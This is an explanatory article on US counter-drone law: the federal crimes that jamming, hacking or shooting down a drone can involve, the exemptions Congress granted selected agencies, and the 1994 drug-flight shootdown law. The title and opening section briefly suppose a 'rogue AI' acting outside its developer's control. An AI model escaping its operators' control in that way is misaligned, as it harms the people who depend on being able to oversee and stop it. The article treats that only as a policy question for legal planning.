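# Counter-drone authority in US law: the exemptions Congress gave selected agencies, and whether defence against rogue AI would need the same

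## How drones are stopped and why it took acts of Congress

A drone is an aircraft with no one aboard. The federal term, unmanned aircraft system, also covers the controller on the ground and the radio link between the two. People in the United States use drones to take photographs, deliver packages and monitor crops. Smugglers use them to carry drugs over the southern border and contraband into prisons. GAO's *Counter-Drone Technologies* (2022), a short explainer from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, projected that the country would have more than two million drones by 2024.

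A guard who wants to stop a drone can block its radio signals, take over its controls or knock it out of the air. Any of those acts may be a federal crime, because laws against wiretapping, computer intrusion and attacks on aircraft also cover drones. Congress has exempted particular agencies from those laws: the Defense and Energy Departments in 2016, the Homeland Security and Justice Departments in 2018, and trained state and local police in 2025. Stopping a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operator in ways that cause or threaten harm, could also mean breaking into computers and intercepting communications. People who plan for that might study the drone laws to see how long Congress took to lift similar prohibitions, and for whom.

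### The parts of a drone system and the ways to stop it

A typical small drone carries electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a computer that keeps it level. The pilot's controller sends steering commands by radio, and the drone sends video back the same way. Most drones also have a receiver for GPS or another satellite positioning system, which the computer uses to work out the drone's location. This lets the drone hover in one spot, follow a preset route, or fly home if it loses contact with the controller.

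Defenders have to find a drone before they can stop it. Radar, infrared cameras and microphones detect the drone itself, while radio receivers detect the signals between it and its controller. None of these methods is fully reliable. According to GAO, power lines, LED lights and birds can weaken detection or set off false alarms.

Jamming is the most common way to stop a drone, according to a 2019 Bard College count that GAO cites. The jammer blocks the pilot's commands by transmitting a stronger signal than the controller's, and the drone typically lands or flies back to where it started. This makes jamming attractive above a crowd, since the drone doesn't fall. But *How Counter-Drone Technologies Are Evolving* points out that jamming this link may not stop a drone that flies without transmitting to a remote operator. A guard can instead jam the satellite signal that the drone uses to find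 its position, but this may also disrupt other receivers nearby.

Spoofing means sending the drone false signals. The guard imitates the controller's commands or the satellite signal, and the pilot loses control of where the drone goes. A takeover of the link, which officials usually call hacking, exploits a weakness in the radio connection or the onboard processors. Done well, it lets the guard fly the drone in place of the pilot and choose where it lands.

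The remaining methods are physical. A net can catch a drone, and a projectile or a laser can disable or destroy it. These methods do not depend on the radio link, so they can work against a drone that jamming does not stop. However, a falling or exploding drone can injure people and damage property below.

Which of these a guard can sensibly use depends heavily on the location. A powerful long-range jammer may suit a remote military base, but in a city or near an airport it could cut off vital communications. In 2022 GAO judged that few systems could successfully jam or disable a drone, and that many of those worked only within about 1,000 feet.

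### Why stopping a drone can be a crime

The legal problem comes from three definitions that Congress wrote broadly, mostly for other purposes. The criminal code defines an "aircraft" as any contrivance invented, used or designed to fly, so a two-pound quadcopter counts, and disabling it can amount to aircraft sabotage. The computer-crime statute covers nearly any computer connected to the internet, which could include a drone's controls, so hacking them could be computer intrusion. The drone's radio link carries electronic communications, whose content the Wiretap Act protects even when one machine is merely passing data to another. The aviation and communications regulators and the Justice and Homeland Security Departments set out this analysis in a joint advisory to anyone thinking of buying counter-drone equipment (FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS, 2020).

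The four agencies described the danger of prosecution almost entirely in conditional terms, writing that a given method "may implicate" a given law, depending on how the equipment works and who uses it. *America Is Not Ready for the Drone Threat*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued more bluntly that without an exemption, even seizing a two-pound drone would violate laws meant for manned aircraft. The agencies' cautious account is probably the better guide to the law, but the uncertainty hindered them much as a clear prohibition would have.

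The best evidence for that is the transcript of a hearing held on 6 June 2018 by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *S. 2836, The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018* (2019). Hayley Chang, then deputy general counsel of the Homeland Security Department, testified that she could not say with confidence how many criminal statutes a counter-drone operation might violate. Her department could not buy jammers because its rules barred it from spending money on equipment that was illegal to use. It could test them only in sterile conditions, which she thought was poor preparation for using them in Manhattan. Angela Stubblefield of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 235 counter-drone systems on the market, from 155 vendors in 20 countries. Scott Brunner of the FBI testified that the bureau could not lawfully use any of them in the United States.

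Brunner also said that an agent who saw a drone threatening people would do whatever he could to stop it, regardless of the statute. If he is right, the criminal law would not have stopped an officer from acting in a real emergency, but it did stop his agency from buying counter-drone equipment, testing it or training anyone to use it. Without that equipment, an officer has little chance of bringing down a drone.

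### What an exemption does

Congress's remedy is a clause that usually opens with the word "notwithstanding". The clause names certain laws and lets certain officials take certain actions for certain purposes despite them. The named laws still apply outside those limits. Under the 2018 exemption, for example, a Secret Service officer who jams a drone closing in on the president commits no crime under the listed laws, but a stadium's private security guard who uses an identical jammer has no such protection. Chang called the opening line of the 2018 bill "the heart of the issue", since without it front-line officers would risk criminal penalties for doing their jobs.

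Warrants, which judges grant case by case, would not have solved the problem, because the orders available under the surveillance laws fit drone defence badly. FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS explained that police can get an order to collect signalling data only to further an ongoing criminal investigation, and that private parties cannot get one at all. Police therefore could not get one simply to guard a parade. In certain emergencies, the Wiretap Act lets police intercept communications first and apply to a judge within 48 hours. That might help with reading a drone's signals, but an order to intercept communications does not permit anyone to destroy an aircraft.

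Senator Ron Johnson, who chaired the 2018 hearing, pressed the witnesses on why drones should be treated differently from dangerous people, whom police may disarm without going to court. Chang answered that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, governs both situations and would still govern drone seizures after the bill passed, so the force would still have to be reasonable. But a police officer who takes a gun from a gunman commits no federal offence, while one who disables an aircraft can commit one, however reasonable the officer's conduct. An exemption removes that criminal liability but leaves the Fourth Amendment's limits in place.

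A waiver is weaker because it only lets an agency relax its own rules. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used its waiver rules to let police transmit with approved counter-drone equipment, one of several steps it announced in *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. The FCC could waive these regulations because they were its own, but neither it nor any other agency could have waived the Aircraft Sabotage Act, which is a statute.

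Lastly, immunity from suit protects an official against a claim for damages, while an exemption prevents a conviction. The four agencies' advisory treats civil liability separately, giving as examples physical damage from a downed drone and lawsuits over unlawful interception. Immunity and exemption can overlap, because the wiretap chapter contains its own right to sue, and an exemption from the whole chapter plausibly removes that claim as well. A bystander hurt by falling wreckage would sue under other law, which the 2018 clause does not mention.

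### From the first incidents to the first powers

Drones were turning up at sensitive places in Washington by the summer of 2014. PBS reported that federal park police investigated a small quadcopter near the Lincoln Memorial that July. An accident on 26 January 2015 drew a large response. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*U.S. Attorney's Office Will Not Pursue Charges Against Man Whose Errant Drone*, 2015), a man was flying a borrowed quadcopter outside his apartment window at about 3 a.m. when it climbed to roughly 100 feet and headed west. He could not get it back, expected it to crash somewhere on the Mall, and went to sleep. It crashed on the White House grounds, and officers locked down the perimeter for about two hours. Investigators found that the drone was not under its controller's direction when it crashed, so jamming the control link would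 probably not have stopped it.

Deliberate drone attacks had already begun abroad. Brunner (2018) told the Senate committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Scott Brunner*, that the Islamic State (ISIS) had been using cheap commercial drones for attacks and reconnaissance in Syria and Iraq for more than two years. At the hearing, the senators watched an ISIS propaganda video in which a drone dropped a grenade on an Iraqi target.

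The table sets these events beside the grants of authority. The dates of the 2018 and 2025 laws come from the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (section 124n). The information on the 2026 rules comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned* (2026) and HSToday's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies*.

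| Date | Event | Time since the White House crash | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Park police investigate a quadcopter near the Lincoln Memorial | – | PBS |
| 26 January 2015 | A drone out of its pilot's control crashes at the White House | – | U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia |
| By mid-2016 | ISIS is using commercial drones for attacks in Syria and Iraq | About 1½ years | Brunner |
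| December 2016 | Congress grants counter-drone powers to the Defense and Energy Departments | Just under 2 years | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| 5 October 2018 | Congress grants them to the Homeland Security and Justice Departments | 3 years 8 months | U.S. Code |
| 18 December 2025 | Congress extends them to trained state and local agencies (SAFER SKIES Act) | Nearly 11 years | U.S. Code |
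| 1 July 2026 | Rules for state and local agencies take effect | 11 years 5 months | Congressional Research Service; HSToday |

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Counting from mid-2016, when ISIS was already attacking with drones, the Defense and Energy Departments waited about half a year for authority to stop drones, the Homeland Security and Justice Departments a little over two years, and the police nine and a half. Whichever date is used, the police waited longest by far, although they are the most likely to be on the scene. David Glawe, the Homeland Security Department's intelligence chief in 2018, told senators that he had been in a crowd of 25,000 at a road race in Davenport, Iowa, and seen six drones overhead. The race ranked too low for federal protection, and the local police had no power to act.

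Some of this slowness was deliberate. The FAA favoured a phased approach because most counter-drone equipment came from war zones and could disturb the navigation systems of ordinary aircraft. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2018 bill and questioned whether new powers were necessary when the Defense Department already had some. Chang replied that the Defense Department could protect only certain critical assets of its own, which did not include federal courts, people protected by the Secret Service or public events. A single act of Congress was never enough because each grant covered only the agencies and purposes written into it, and everyone else had to ask Congress again.

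It also shows how Congress responds to a warning. Johnson said in 2018 that the country should thank its "lucky stars" that no tragedy had happened yet. Congress might well have moved faster if one had.

A working defence also took longer than the dates of the grants suggest. About eighteen months after the Defense Department received its powers, Stubblefield described a slow and methodical effort, still under way, to fit the equipment safely into civilian airspace. State and local agencies had to wait after December 2025, because their officers could not lawfully jam, seize control of or shoot down a drone until they had completed federal training, and the rules for that training did not appear until July 2026.

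## The federal crimes that disabling a drone can involve

Most of the laws that a counter-drone operation might break date from the 1980s, and they apply to drones unevenly, in places poorly. Congress passed the original version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the present form of the Aircraft Sabotage Act in one long law on 12 October 1984. Two years later, a single act on electronic privacy extended the Wiretap Act to electronic communications, created the Pen/Trap statute and outlawed interference with satellites, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the wiretap chapter.

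The FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS wrote their 2020 advisory for police forces, airports, stadium owners and others who had no exemption. It is not legally binding and does not cover what police may do in an emergency. Its most useful point is that legality depends on what equipment does. Using a system sold as "passive" or "detection only" can still be illegal if it decodes a signal that the law protects.

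### Reading the drone's signals

The four agencies thought radar less likely to raise concerns under the surveillance laws, because it bounces radio waves off the drone and reads nothing that the drone transmits. They took the same view of infrared cameras and microphones. A receiver that decodes the drone's own signals is more likely to raise concerns, because those signals are communications.

The Wiretap Act forbids intentionally intercepting the contents of an electronic communication, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). "Contents" covers any information about the substance or meaning of a message, so it plainly includes a drone's video feed and may include the pilot's steering commands. Knowingly disclosing intercepted contents is a separate offence with the same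 maximum, so a stadium guard who unlawfully captured the video and forwarded it to a colleague could commit two crimes. Under 18 U.S.C. 2512, it is also generally a crime to possess or sell equipment primarily useful for secret interception. Federal, state and local governments and their contractors are exempt from that section in the normal course of government work, but a stadium's own security company is not.

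The Pen/Trap statute (18 U.S.C. 3121–3127) covers information other than the content of a communication. It prohibits installing or using a device that records, decodes or captures the dialling, routing, addressing or signalling information that accompanies a communication, unless a court order or an exception applies. For a drone, this information could include its serial number and its radio's hardware address, which a detection system may collect to tell drones apart.

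The Wiretap Act has an exception for signals that are readily accessible to the public, but the Pen/Trap statute does not. The agencies also noted that the Pen/Trap exceptions apply only to providers of communication services. On this reading, a guard might be free to watch a drone's unencrypted video but commit a crime by recording its serial number, even though recording the serial number is much less intrusive.

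Two of the Wiretap Act's exceptions may cover drone signals. Under 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(g), anyone may intercept an electronic communication that is "readily accessible to the general public", or a radio communication transmitted by an "aeronautical communications system". The Act's definitions exclude a radio communication from the first exception if it is scrambled or encrypted, or if it travels over a common carrier's system. That exception therefore doesn't cover drones with encrypted links, and probably doesn't cover drones flown over a mobile phone network. The aeronautical exception has no such limits, and the four agencies accepted that a drone's control system may qualify for it.

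However, they added that existing case law raises questions about the scope of both exceptions, and cited *Joffe v. Google*, a 2013 federal appeals court decision that the Supreme Court declined to review in 2014. Such questions can arise because both exceptions depend at least partly on the term "radio communication", which the Act's definitions section does not define. If the term means anything sent by radio, the aeronautical exception could cover even an encrypted drone link. If it means something narrower, such as broadcasts that people listen to, neither the aeronautical exception nor the definition of "readily accessible" applies to a drone's stream of data. A cautious lawyer advising a police department would have to plan for the narrower reading.

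The remaining exceptions fit drones poorly. People may intercept a transmission that is causing harmful interference to a lawful station, but only as far as needed to identify its source. Police may intercept a computer trespasser's communications with the permission of the computer's owner, but flying a drone over a stadium does not involve breaking into the stadium's computers.

### Breaking into its computer

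The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines a computer as any electronic device that processes data at high speed, except automated typewriters, hand-held calculators and similar devices. A drone's onboard processor easily fits this definition, and it is a protected computer if its use affects interstate commerce or communication. The machines running a rogue AI would probably also meet that test.

A guard who breaks into a drone's link and reads its position obtains information from a computer without authorization, which usually carries up to one year in prison. Sending a command that locks the pilot out can be more serious. Under the Act, "damage" includes corrupting data or software or making a system unavailable to its user, so the drone need not be physically harmed. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, which include losses of $5,000 within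 a year, a physical injury and a threat to public safety. Otherwise the maximum is generally one year. A guard who takes over a $500 quadcopter and lands it safely in an empty car park therefore probably risks up to a year in prison, while one who sends the same command and drops the drone towards a crowd could face ten years, or life if the guard recklessly causes a death.

This statute applies less clearly to jamming. Its damage offences require either unauthorized access or the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command", and a jammer that emits only noise arguably does neither. The four agencies still advised buyers to check whether jammers comply with the Act.

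### Destroying or seizing an aircraft

Shooting down a drone with a shotgun avoids these problems with signals and computers but can violate the Aircraft Sabotage Act. Under 18 U.S.C. 32(a)(1), anyone who wilfully damages, destroys, disables or wrecks an aircraft faces up to 20 years in prison, and an attempt carries the same maximum. The prosecutor does not have to show that the act endangered anyone.

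The next section of the U.S. Code, on motor vehicles, is narrower, covering only people who intend to endanger someone on board or who show a reckless disregard for human life. It therefore does not cover a police officer who carefully disables a smuggler's parked van, but the aircraft section may cover one who carefully disables a smuggler's drone, even though a drone never has anyone aboard.

A defendant could argue that section 32(a)(1) does not cover a hobbyist's quadcopter. The section applies to aircraft in the "special aircraft jurisdiction of the United States" and to civil aircraft used in interstate, overseas or foreign air commerce. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the aircraft-piracy chapter limit that special jurisdiction to aircraft "in flight", a period that begins when all the external doors close after boarding and normally ends when a door opens to let passengers out. A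 quadcopter has no doors or passengers, so the defendant could say that it is never in flight in this sense, and that a hobbyist's drone circling a stadium is not used in interstate air commerce either. The argument is reasonable, but an officer who relied on it would risk up to 20 years in prison.

Aircraft piracy, 49 U.S.C. 46502, is the federal offence of hijacking. The minimum sentence is 20 years, and if someone dies the penalty is death or life imprisonment. The four agencies described the crime as seizing or exercising control of an aircraft with "wrongful intent", and warned that acting without legal authority could supply that intent. *Aircraft Piracy Within Special Aircraft Jurisdiction* (1999), a page from the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, supports their warning. It cites appeals court decisions from 1971 and 1978 for the view that "wrongful intent" means only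 an intent to take control without any legal right to do so, in which case a guard's good motives would be no defence.

But the agencies' summary left out the rest of the definition, which requires force, violence, a threat of either, or intimidation. A radio takeover involves no force in the ordinary sense, and there is nobody on a drone to intimidate. The manual cites a decision that displaying a dangerous weapon is enough force, but a displayed weapon only affects someone who can see it. Piracy looks like the weakest charge a prosecutor might bring against a guard who hacks a drone, though it fits a guard who catches one in a net slightly better.

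### Jamming and the radio laws

A guard who jams a drone's GPS receiver may be guilty of interfering with a satellite. Under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the operation of a satellite* (2017), anyone who intentionally obstructs or hinders a satellite transmission without the operator's authority faces up to ten years in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Interference With the Operation of a Satellite*, the section is meant to cover signals in either direction between the ground and the satellite. The guard may therefore have broken the law even if the satellite is working perfectly, because the signal did not reach the drone. Jamming only the pilot's control link does not raise this problem unless that link also runs through a satellite.

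Jammers rarely affect only their target, so they may disrupt communications protected by 18 U.S.C. 1362. The section covers systems that the federal government operates or that serve its military or civil defence functions. The U.S. Code's *Communication lines, stations or systems* traces it to a law of 1909 and sets a maximum of ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully or maliciously interferes with such a system or delays a message on it. The Department of Justice's *Destruction Of Government Property* calls the section "expansive" because it reaches private systems that the government uses for those functions. In FindLaw's *United States v. Turpin*, for example, prosecutors won convictions under section 1362 after two men cut down and stole copper communication wire in 1993 from a railroad that carried military materials.

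A stadium guard could commit this offence by using a jammer that also blocks a phone network or Wi-Fi that emergency workers rely on for civil defence. Blocking it purely by accident should not count, because the offence requires wilfulness or malice. A guard who knew the jammer could affect that network and used it anyway would be in a weaker position.

The Communications Act adds three rules on radio equipment, which the FCC administers:

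- Section 301 requires a licence to transmit on many frequencies. It affects even harmless equipment, since a stadium needs a licence before it can use radar to look for drones.
- Section 302a bars most non-federal bodies from making, importing, selling or using jammers.
- Section 333 forbids wilful or malicious interference with any radio station that the FCC has licensed or authorized, or that the federal government operates.

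A drone's controller may well transmit on a frequency that needs no licence, but the law may still protect it, because the four agencies count unlicensed radio as authorized if it follows the FCC's rules. How far the FCC may allow police jamming was still in dispute in August 2026, when CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the agency to reconsider four counter-drone decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

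### One drone over a stadium

Suppose a small drone hovers over a full stadium, and a guard with no exemption can respond in five ways. The table combines the four agencies' analysis with the wording of the statutes. An entry means the act might break the law, not that a court would convict.

| What the guard does | Surveillance laws | Computer crime | Aircraft crimes | Radio and satellite laws |
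|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the drone by radar | None likely | None | None | Section 301, if the radar has no licence |
| Tracks it by decoding its signal | Pen/Trap statute for the serial number; Wiretap Act for the video and perhaps the commands | None if the receiver only listens | None | None if the receiver only listens |
| Jams it | None if the jammer reads nothing | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a poor fit | Aircraft Sabotage Act, if jamming disables the drone | Sections 302a and 333; 18 U.S.C. 1367 for GPS; 18 U.S.C. 1362 if it blocks government or civil defence systems |
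| Takes it over | Both laws, if the guard decodes the link first | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Aircraft Sabotage Act; aircraft piracy, but a poor fit | Sections 301, 302a and 333, depending on the transmitter; 18 U.S.C. 1367 for false GPS signals |
| Shoots it down | None | None | Aircraft Sabotage Act | None |

Taking control of the drone gives the guard the best chance of landing it away from the crowd, but it may break laws in all four columns. Shooting it down breaks only one of these federal laws, so a guard trying to minimise the number of possible federal charges would choose the method most dangerous to the people underneath. State laws, which the agencies left aside, would also restrict firing a gun in a stadium.

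Decoding the signal is also legally riskier than using radar, even though a receiver that only listens cannot interfere with communications. A police department in 2020 therefore faced legal doubts even if it only decoded the signal and did nothing to the drone.

### Why the exceptions for police did not settle the matter

Some of these laws already had exceptions for police. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030(f), exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a federal intelligence agency. The satellite section has a similar clause, 18 U.S.C. 1367(b), though it does not mention the states. Guarding a crowd against a drone is surely a protective activity. On their face, these exceptions already allowed the FBI to hack a drone in 2018, yet Brunner testified that the bureau could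 not lawfully use any counter-drone system on the market.

Much of the difficulty comes from the words "lawfully authorized" in section 1030(f). The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime*, a guide to the computer-crime laws, describes the subsection as disclaiming any application to "otherwise permissible" police work. If that is right, the exception confers no authority, and an agency has to find its authority elsewhere. So if taking over a drone counts as sabotage under the aircraft laws, it is not otherwise permissible, and the agency arguably loses the computer-crime exception too.

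A more generous reading would not have helped much, because section 1030(f) applies only to section 1030 and cannot excuse a breach of the Wiretap Act. Section 32 has no exception for police. To act safely, an agency must comply with every law in its row of the table, and the built-in exceptions cover one or two of those laws for an agency and none for a private guard.

A prosecutor would probably be reluctant to charge an officer who had just protected a stadium from a drone. The decisions cited in the official guidance on piracy, communication lines and radio interception involved hijackers, wire thieves and Google, and none concerned someone protecting a crowd from a drone. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service still wrote only that the surveillance laws "may be implicated" when police read a drone's signals, in *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft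 Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026).

The acting attorney general put part of that reluctance in writing on 12 June 2026, in the Department of Justice's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Under the memo, federal prosecutors are not to bring Wiretap Act or Pen/Trap charges against people working for or with state and local agencies who detected or tracked drones before 1 December 2026, if federal training was the only legal requirement they had missed. The acting attorney general also conceded in the memo that the complexity of the two laws "may have often deterred actions that were fully lawful".

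This admission from the department that enforces these laws suggests that some police forces may have gone without detection equipment they could have used legally. However, the memo's assurance did not cover jamming, takeover or shooting, and the memo did not mention the Aircraft Sabotage Act. It also did not change the law, so it would not stop a drone pilot from suing over an unlawful interception.

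### Whether the laws bind federal officers

Some lawyers would reply that criminal laws written for the public do not bind government officers. This argument has some support. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court recognized that a law covering everyone may implicitly leave out public officers where including them would be absurd, such as applying a speed limit to a policeman chasing a criminal or to the driver of a fire engine. In 1984 the Justice Department concluded that a section of the Neutrality Act did not apply to officials acting within their duties. That section forbids launching military expeditions from the United States against countries with which it is at peace.

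The argument fails for the Wiretap Act, however, because Congress defined "person" to include any employee or agent of the United States or of a state. Sections 1030(f) and 1367(b) also count against the argument, because police and intelligence agencies would not need those exceptions if the offences did not otherwise apply to them. But Congress may sometimes add a clause only to remove doubt.

The best evidence on the Aircraft Sabotage Act is the Department of Justice's *United States Assistance to Countries that Shoot Down Civil Aircraft* (1994), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In the early 1990s the United States gave Colombia and Peru flight-tracking information to help them intercept drug smugglers' aircraft. Peru then fired on suspect planes, and Colombia announced that it would destroy them in flight. The Defense Department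 suspended several assistance programmes on 1 May 1994, and the deputy attorney general asked whether American officials could lawfully go on helping. The office issued its opinion on 14 July.

The opinion concerned 18 U.S.C. 32(b)(2), which makes it a crime to destroy a civil aircraft registered in another country. Congress added that clause in 1984, a year after a Soviet military aircraft shot down a Korean airliner. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the clause binds governments as well as private people, for three main reasons. The Justice Department had already sought to prosecute Libyan state agents under the similarly worded section 32(a) for bombing Pan Am Flight 103. President Reagan had presented the 1984 bills largely as a response to terrorism by foreign states. The clause also has no exemption for law enforcement or for planes suspected of carrying contraband.

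The opinion also considered the presumption that general laws do not restrict the government that makes them. It found that this presumption had supported the officials in the Neutrality Act case because that act was meant to strengthen the president's control of foreign policy. The Aircraft Sabotage Act, however, was meant to protect civil aviation from attack, and letting only American officials shoot at civil aircraft would defeat that purpose. The clause would therefore apply directly to Americans who shot down a foreign-registered plane.

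Americans who only supplied tracking data risked liability as accomplices. An accomplice must know of the crime, want it to succeed and do something to help. The officials knew what Colombia and Peru intended, and their data plainly helped. The opinion reasoned that a court could also infer the desire, since anyone who knowingly gives essential help to a grave crime can be taken to want the result. It compared the officials to someone who sells petrol knowing that the buyer will use it to make firebombs for terrorists. It concluded that, without reliable assurances from the two governments, American agencies could not provide information if they could reasonably foresee its use in a shootdown.

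The opinion is limited as a guide to drones because it interpreted only the clause on foreign-registered aircraft and warned that other criminal statutes needed their own analysis. Yet it treated section 32(a), the provision that would concern a federal agent at an American stadium, as having the same reach over government officers. A more serious difference is that the opinion dealt with aircraft carrying people. A drone carries no one, so a court might well find it absurd to imprison an agent for disabling one, just as the Court in *Nardone* found it absurd to fine the policeman for speeding. That is probably the strongest argument that federal agencies never needed an exemption from this law. But the text covers any aircraft, and few agencies would build a programme that depended on a judge reading in an exception.

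The opinion did conclude that an American officer may use deadly force against a civil aircraft without breaking section 32(b)(2) if the officer reasonably believes that the aircraft threatens serious physical harm to someone. It separately concluded that the section does not cover military action during hostilities. If the same reasoning about defending people holds for section 32(a), an agent could lawfully shoot down a drone that was diving at a crowd with a grenade. This fits Brunner's testimony that agents would act regardless of the statute. An agent could not rely on that reasoning to shoot down a drone that was carrying phones into a prison or loitering over a stadium for no clear reason.

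GAO's *Drug Control in Peru* (1994) reported in August that the Defense Department had stopped sharing aircraft tracking data in May because of concerns about liability. The report said the suspension had weakened American and Peruvian efforts against trafficking, and that smugglers flying from Peru to Colombia were taking less trouble to avoid detection.

Congress responded on 5 October 1994, less than three months after the opinion, with 22 U.S.C. 2291-4. The law begins with "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the whole criminal code rather than a list of named offences. It allows authorized agents of a foreign country to damage, disable or destroy an aircraft in that country's airspace if they reasonably suspect it is primarily engaged in drug trafficking. The president must first find that drug trafficking poses an extraordinary threat to the country's national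 security, and that the country has procedures to protect innocent people, including effective means to identify and warn an aircraft before using force. US government employees and agents may then assist, and nobody can sue them or the United States for doing so.

The president made the required findings for Colombia and Peru that December. In 2001 Congress tightened the law by requiring the president to certify each country to Congress within the 12 months before any shootdown. It also required an annual report. Presidents certified Brazil every year from 2004 to 2014 and Colombia every year from 2003 to 2024.

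Congress moved much faster here than it later did on drones. It probably helped that a working programme had stopped and that the Justice Department had explained exactly which law was the obstacle. Even so, the State Department later asked whether contractors who assisted such programmes could be criminally liable, and the Department of Justice (2004) replied that they ordinarily would not be.

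## What each department's exemption permits

Each federal drone exemption lifts particular laws for particular officials, mostly at particular places, and Congress set different limits for each department. None goes as far as the 1994 law on drug flights, which overrode every other law in one phrase. The table compares the exemptions as they have stood since December 2025. The Defense column follows section 130i of the U.S. Code, the Homeland Security column follows section 124n, and the Energy column follows section 6227, *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*.

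| | Defense (section 130i) | Energy (section 6227) | Homeland Security and Justice (section 124n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws lifted | Aircraft piracy, Aircraft Sabotage Act, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, satellite interference, Wiretap Act, Pen/Trap statute | All of title 18, the federal criminal code, but not aircraft piracy, which is in title 49 | The same six laws as Defense |
| Threat required | A threat to a covered facility or asset, as the Secretary of Defense defines it | A threat to a covered facility or asset, as the Secretary of Energy defines it | A credible threat to a covered facility or asset, or (since 2025) a need to enforce the law or protect the public |
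| Sites covered | Sites that serve any of eleven missions, after a risk-based assessment | Nuclear weapons sites that the Secretary identifies | Sites that serve a listed mission, after a risk-based assessment |
| People who may act | Troops, officers, civilian employees and trained contractors with security duties | The Secretary of Energy | Officers, employees, contractors, and detailed or deputized personnel with law enforcement, correctional or security duties |

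### The six permitted actions

Once an exemption applies, officials may do six things, which the three sections describe in nearly identical words:

1. Detect, identify, monitor and track a drone without consent, including by intercepting the signals that control it.
2. Warn the person flying it.
3. Disrupt control of it, for example by jamming.
4. Take over its controls.
5. Seize or confiscate it.
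6. Use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it.

Officials may take the listed actions in any order. A Secret Service officer may jam a drone without first warning its pilot, or shoot it down without first trying to jam it, as long as the action is necessary and any force is reasonable. Defense Department guidance, however, must now require troops to give due consideration to identifying or warning the operator before they disrupt or seize a drone, if that is practicable and would not endanger anyone.

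The other differences are small. Section 124n permits detection and tracking only while the drone is operating. Unlike Energy's older text, sections 130i and 124n mention remote identification as one way to reach the operator. Remote identification is a signal the drone broadcasts to give its identity and location.

All three sections let officials intercept communications "used to control" the drone, but it is unclear how much that phrase covers. The pilot's commands plainly qualify, but the video the drone sends back may qualify only if the pilot is steering by it. Two details favour a broader reading. The word "including" introduces the interception power, which suggests that it is an example and not a limit. Sections 130i and 124n also contain privacy rules for communications "to or from" a drone, and Congress would hardly have needed the words "or from" if officials could capture only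 commands.

Testing is not on the list, although Chang had complained about the limits on it in 2018. Section 124n separately requires Homeland Security and Justice to test equipment and train on it before they use it. Sections 130i and 6227 do not mention testing as a power. A department that tests equipment on its own drone can consent to the interception and the hacking, so it probably needs little protection from the surveillance and computer-crime laws. Tests that also disrupt other people's signals are a harder problem.

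### Which criminal laws each exemption lifts

Congress created the Defense and Energy exemptions in the same act in December 2016. Both began "notwithstanding any provision of title 18", as the Department of Defense (2017) noted when explaining an administration proposal. The phrase lifted the whole criminal code for the permitted actions but left the aircraft piracy law in force. Congress extended Defense's exemption to the piracy law when it rewrote section 130i in December 2017, as the U.S. Code of 2021 shows. It did not do the same for Energy, even when it moved that department's exemption to a new part of the Code in December 2025. Energy therefore has the widest exemption from title 18 but none from the piracy law. This probably matters little in practice, because the piracy law is a poor fit for a radio takeover.

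The same 2017 document makes the fullest official case for lifting the entire code. The proposal would have let the head of any executive department or agency act against drones once the government had issued a common policy. The department found the Wiretap Act, the Pen/Trap statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Aircraft Sabotage Act especially troublesome. It wanted the broader phrase to guard against "unanticipated conflicts with other statutes". Congress did not adopt the government-wide approach. If it had done so in that December's defence act, Homeland Security and Justice would have had their powers ten months earlier, and departments such as Interior and Agriculture could have had them too.

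At the June 2018 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Chang argued that adding exceptions to individual subsections would leave front-line officers uncertain. She said technology was changing faster than the law, and an act that was legal could later be deemed illegal.

Six days later thirteen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sent senators a letter opposing the bill. The ACLU's *Coalition Opposes S. 2836, the Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018* (2018) objected that officials could intercept communications without a warrant and use what they learned for unrelated purposes. Guliani (2018), the ACLU's legislative counsel, argued in *Congress Is Poised to Give Trump Administration Powerful New Spying Powers* that the Wiretap Act's emergency procedure already made the exemption unnecessary.

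That procedure covers only interception, so it could not have replaced the whole exemption. The objection to waiving all of title 18 was stronger, because if the government knew which laws prevented it from acting, Congress could name them.

Congress did so, but late. The version of the U.S. Senate's *Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018* (2018) that the committee reported on 4 September still lifted all of title 18. The ACLU (2018) said that Congress released a modified version in an aviation bill late on 21 September. The House passed that bill five days later, according to the Office of Congressman Michael McCaul's *House Passes Critical Countering Drone Legislation in FAA* (2018). The act of 5 October lifted only the six laws in the table. The civil-liberties campaign is the most likely reason for the change. The sponsors also gave up fairly little, because the six laws included all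 four that the Defense Department had singled out.

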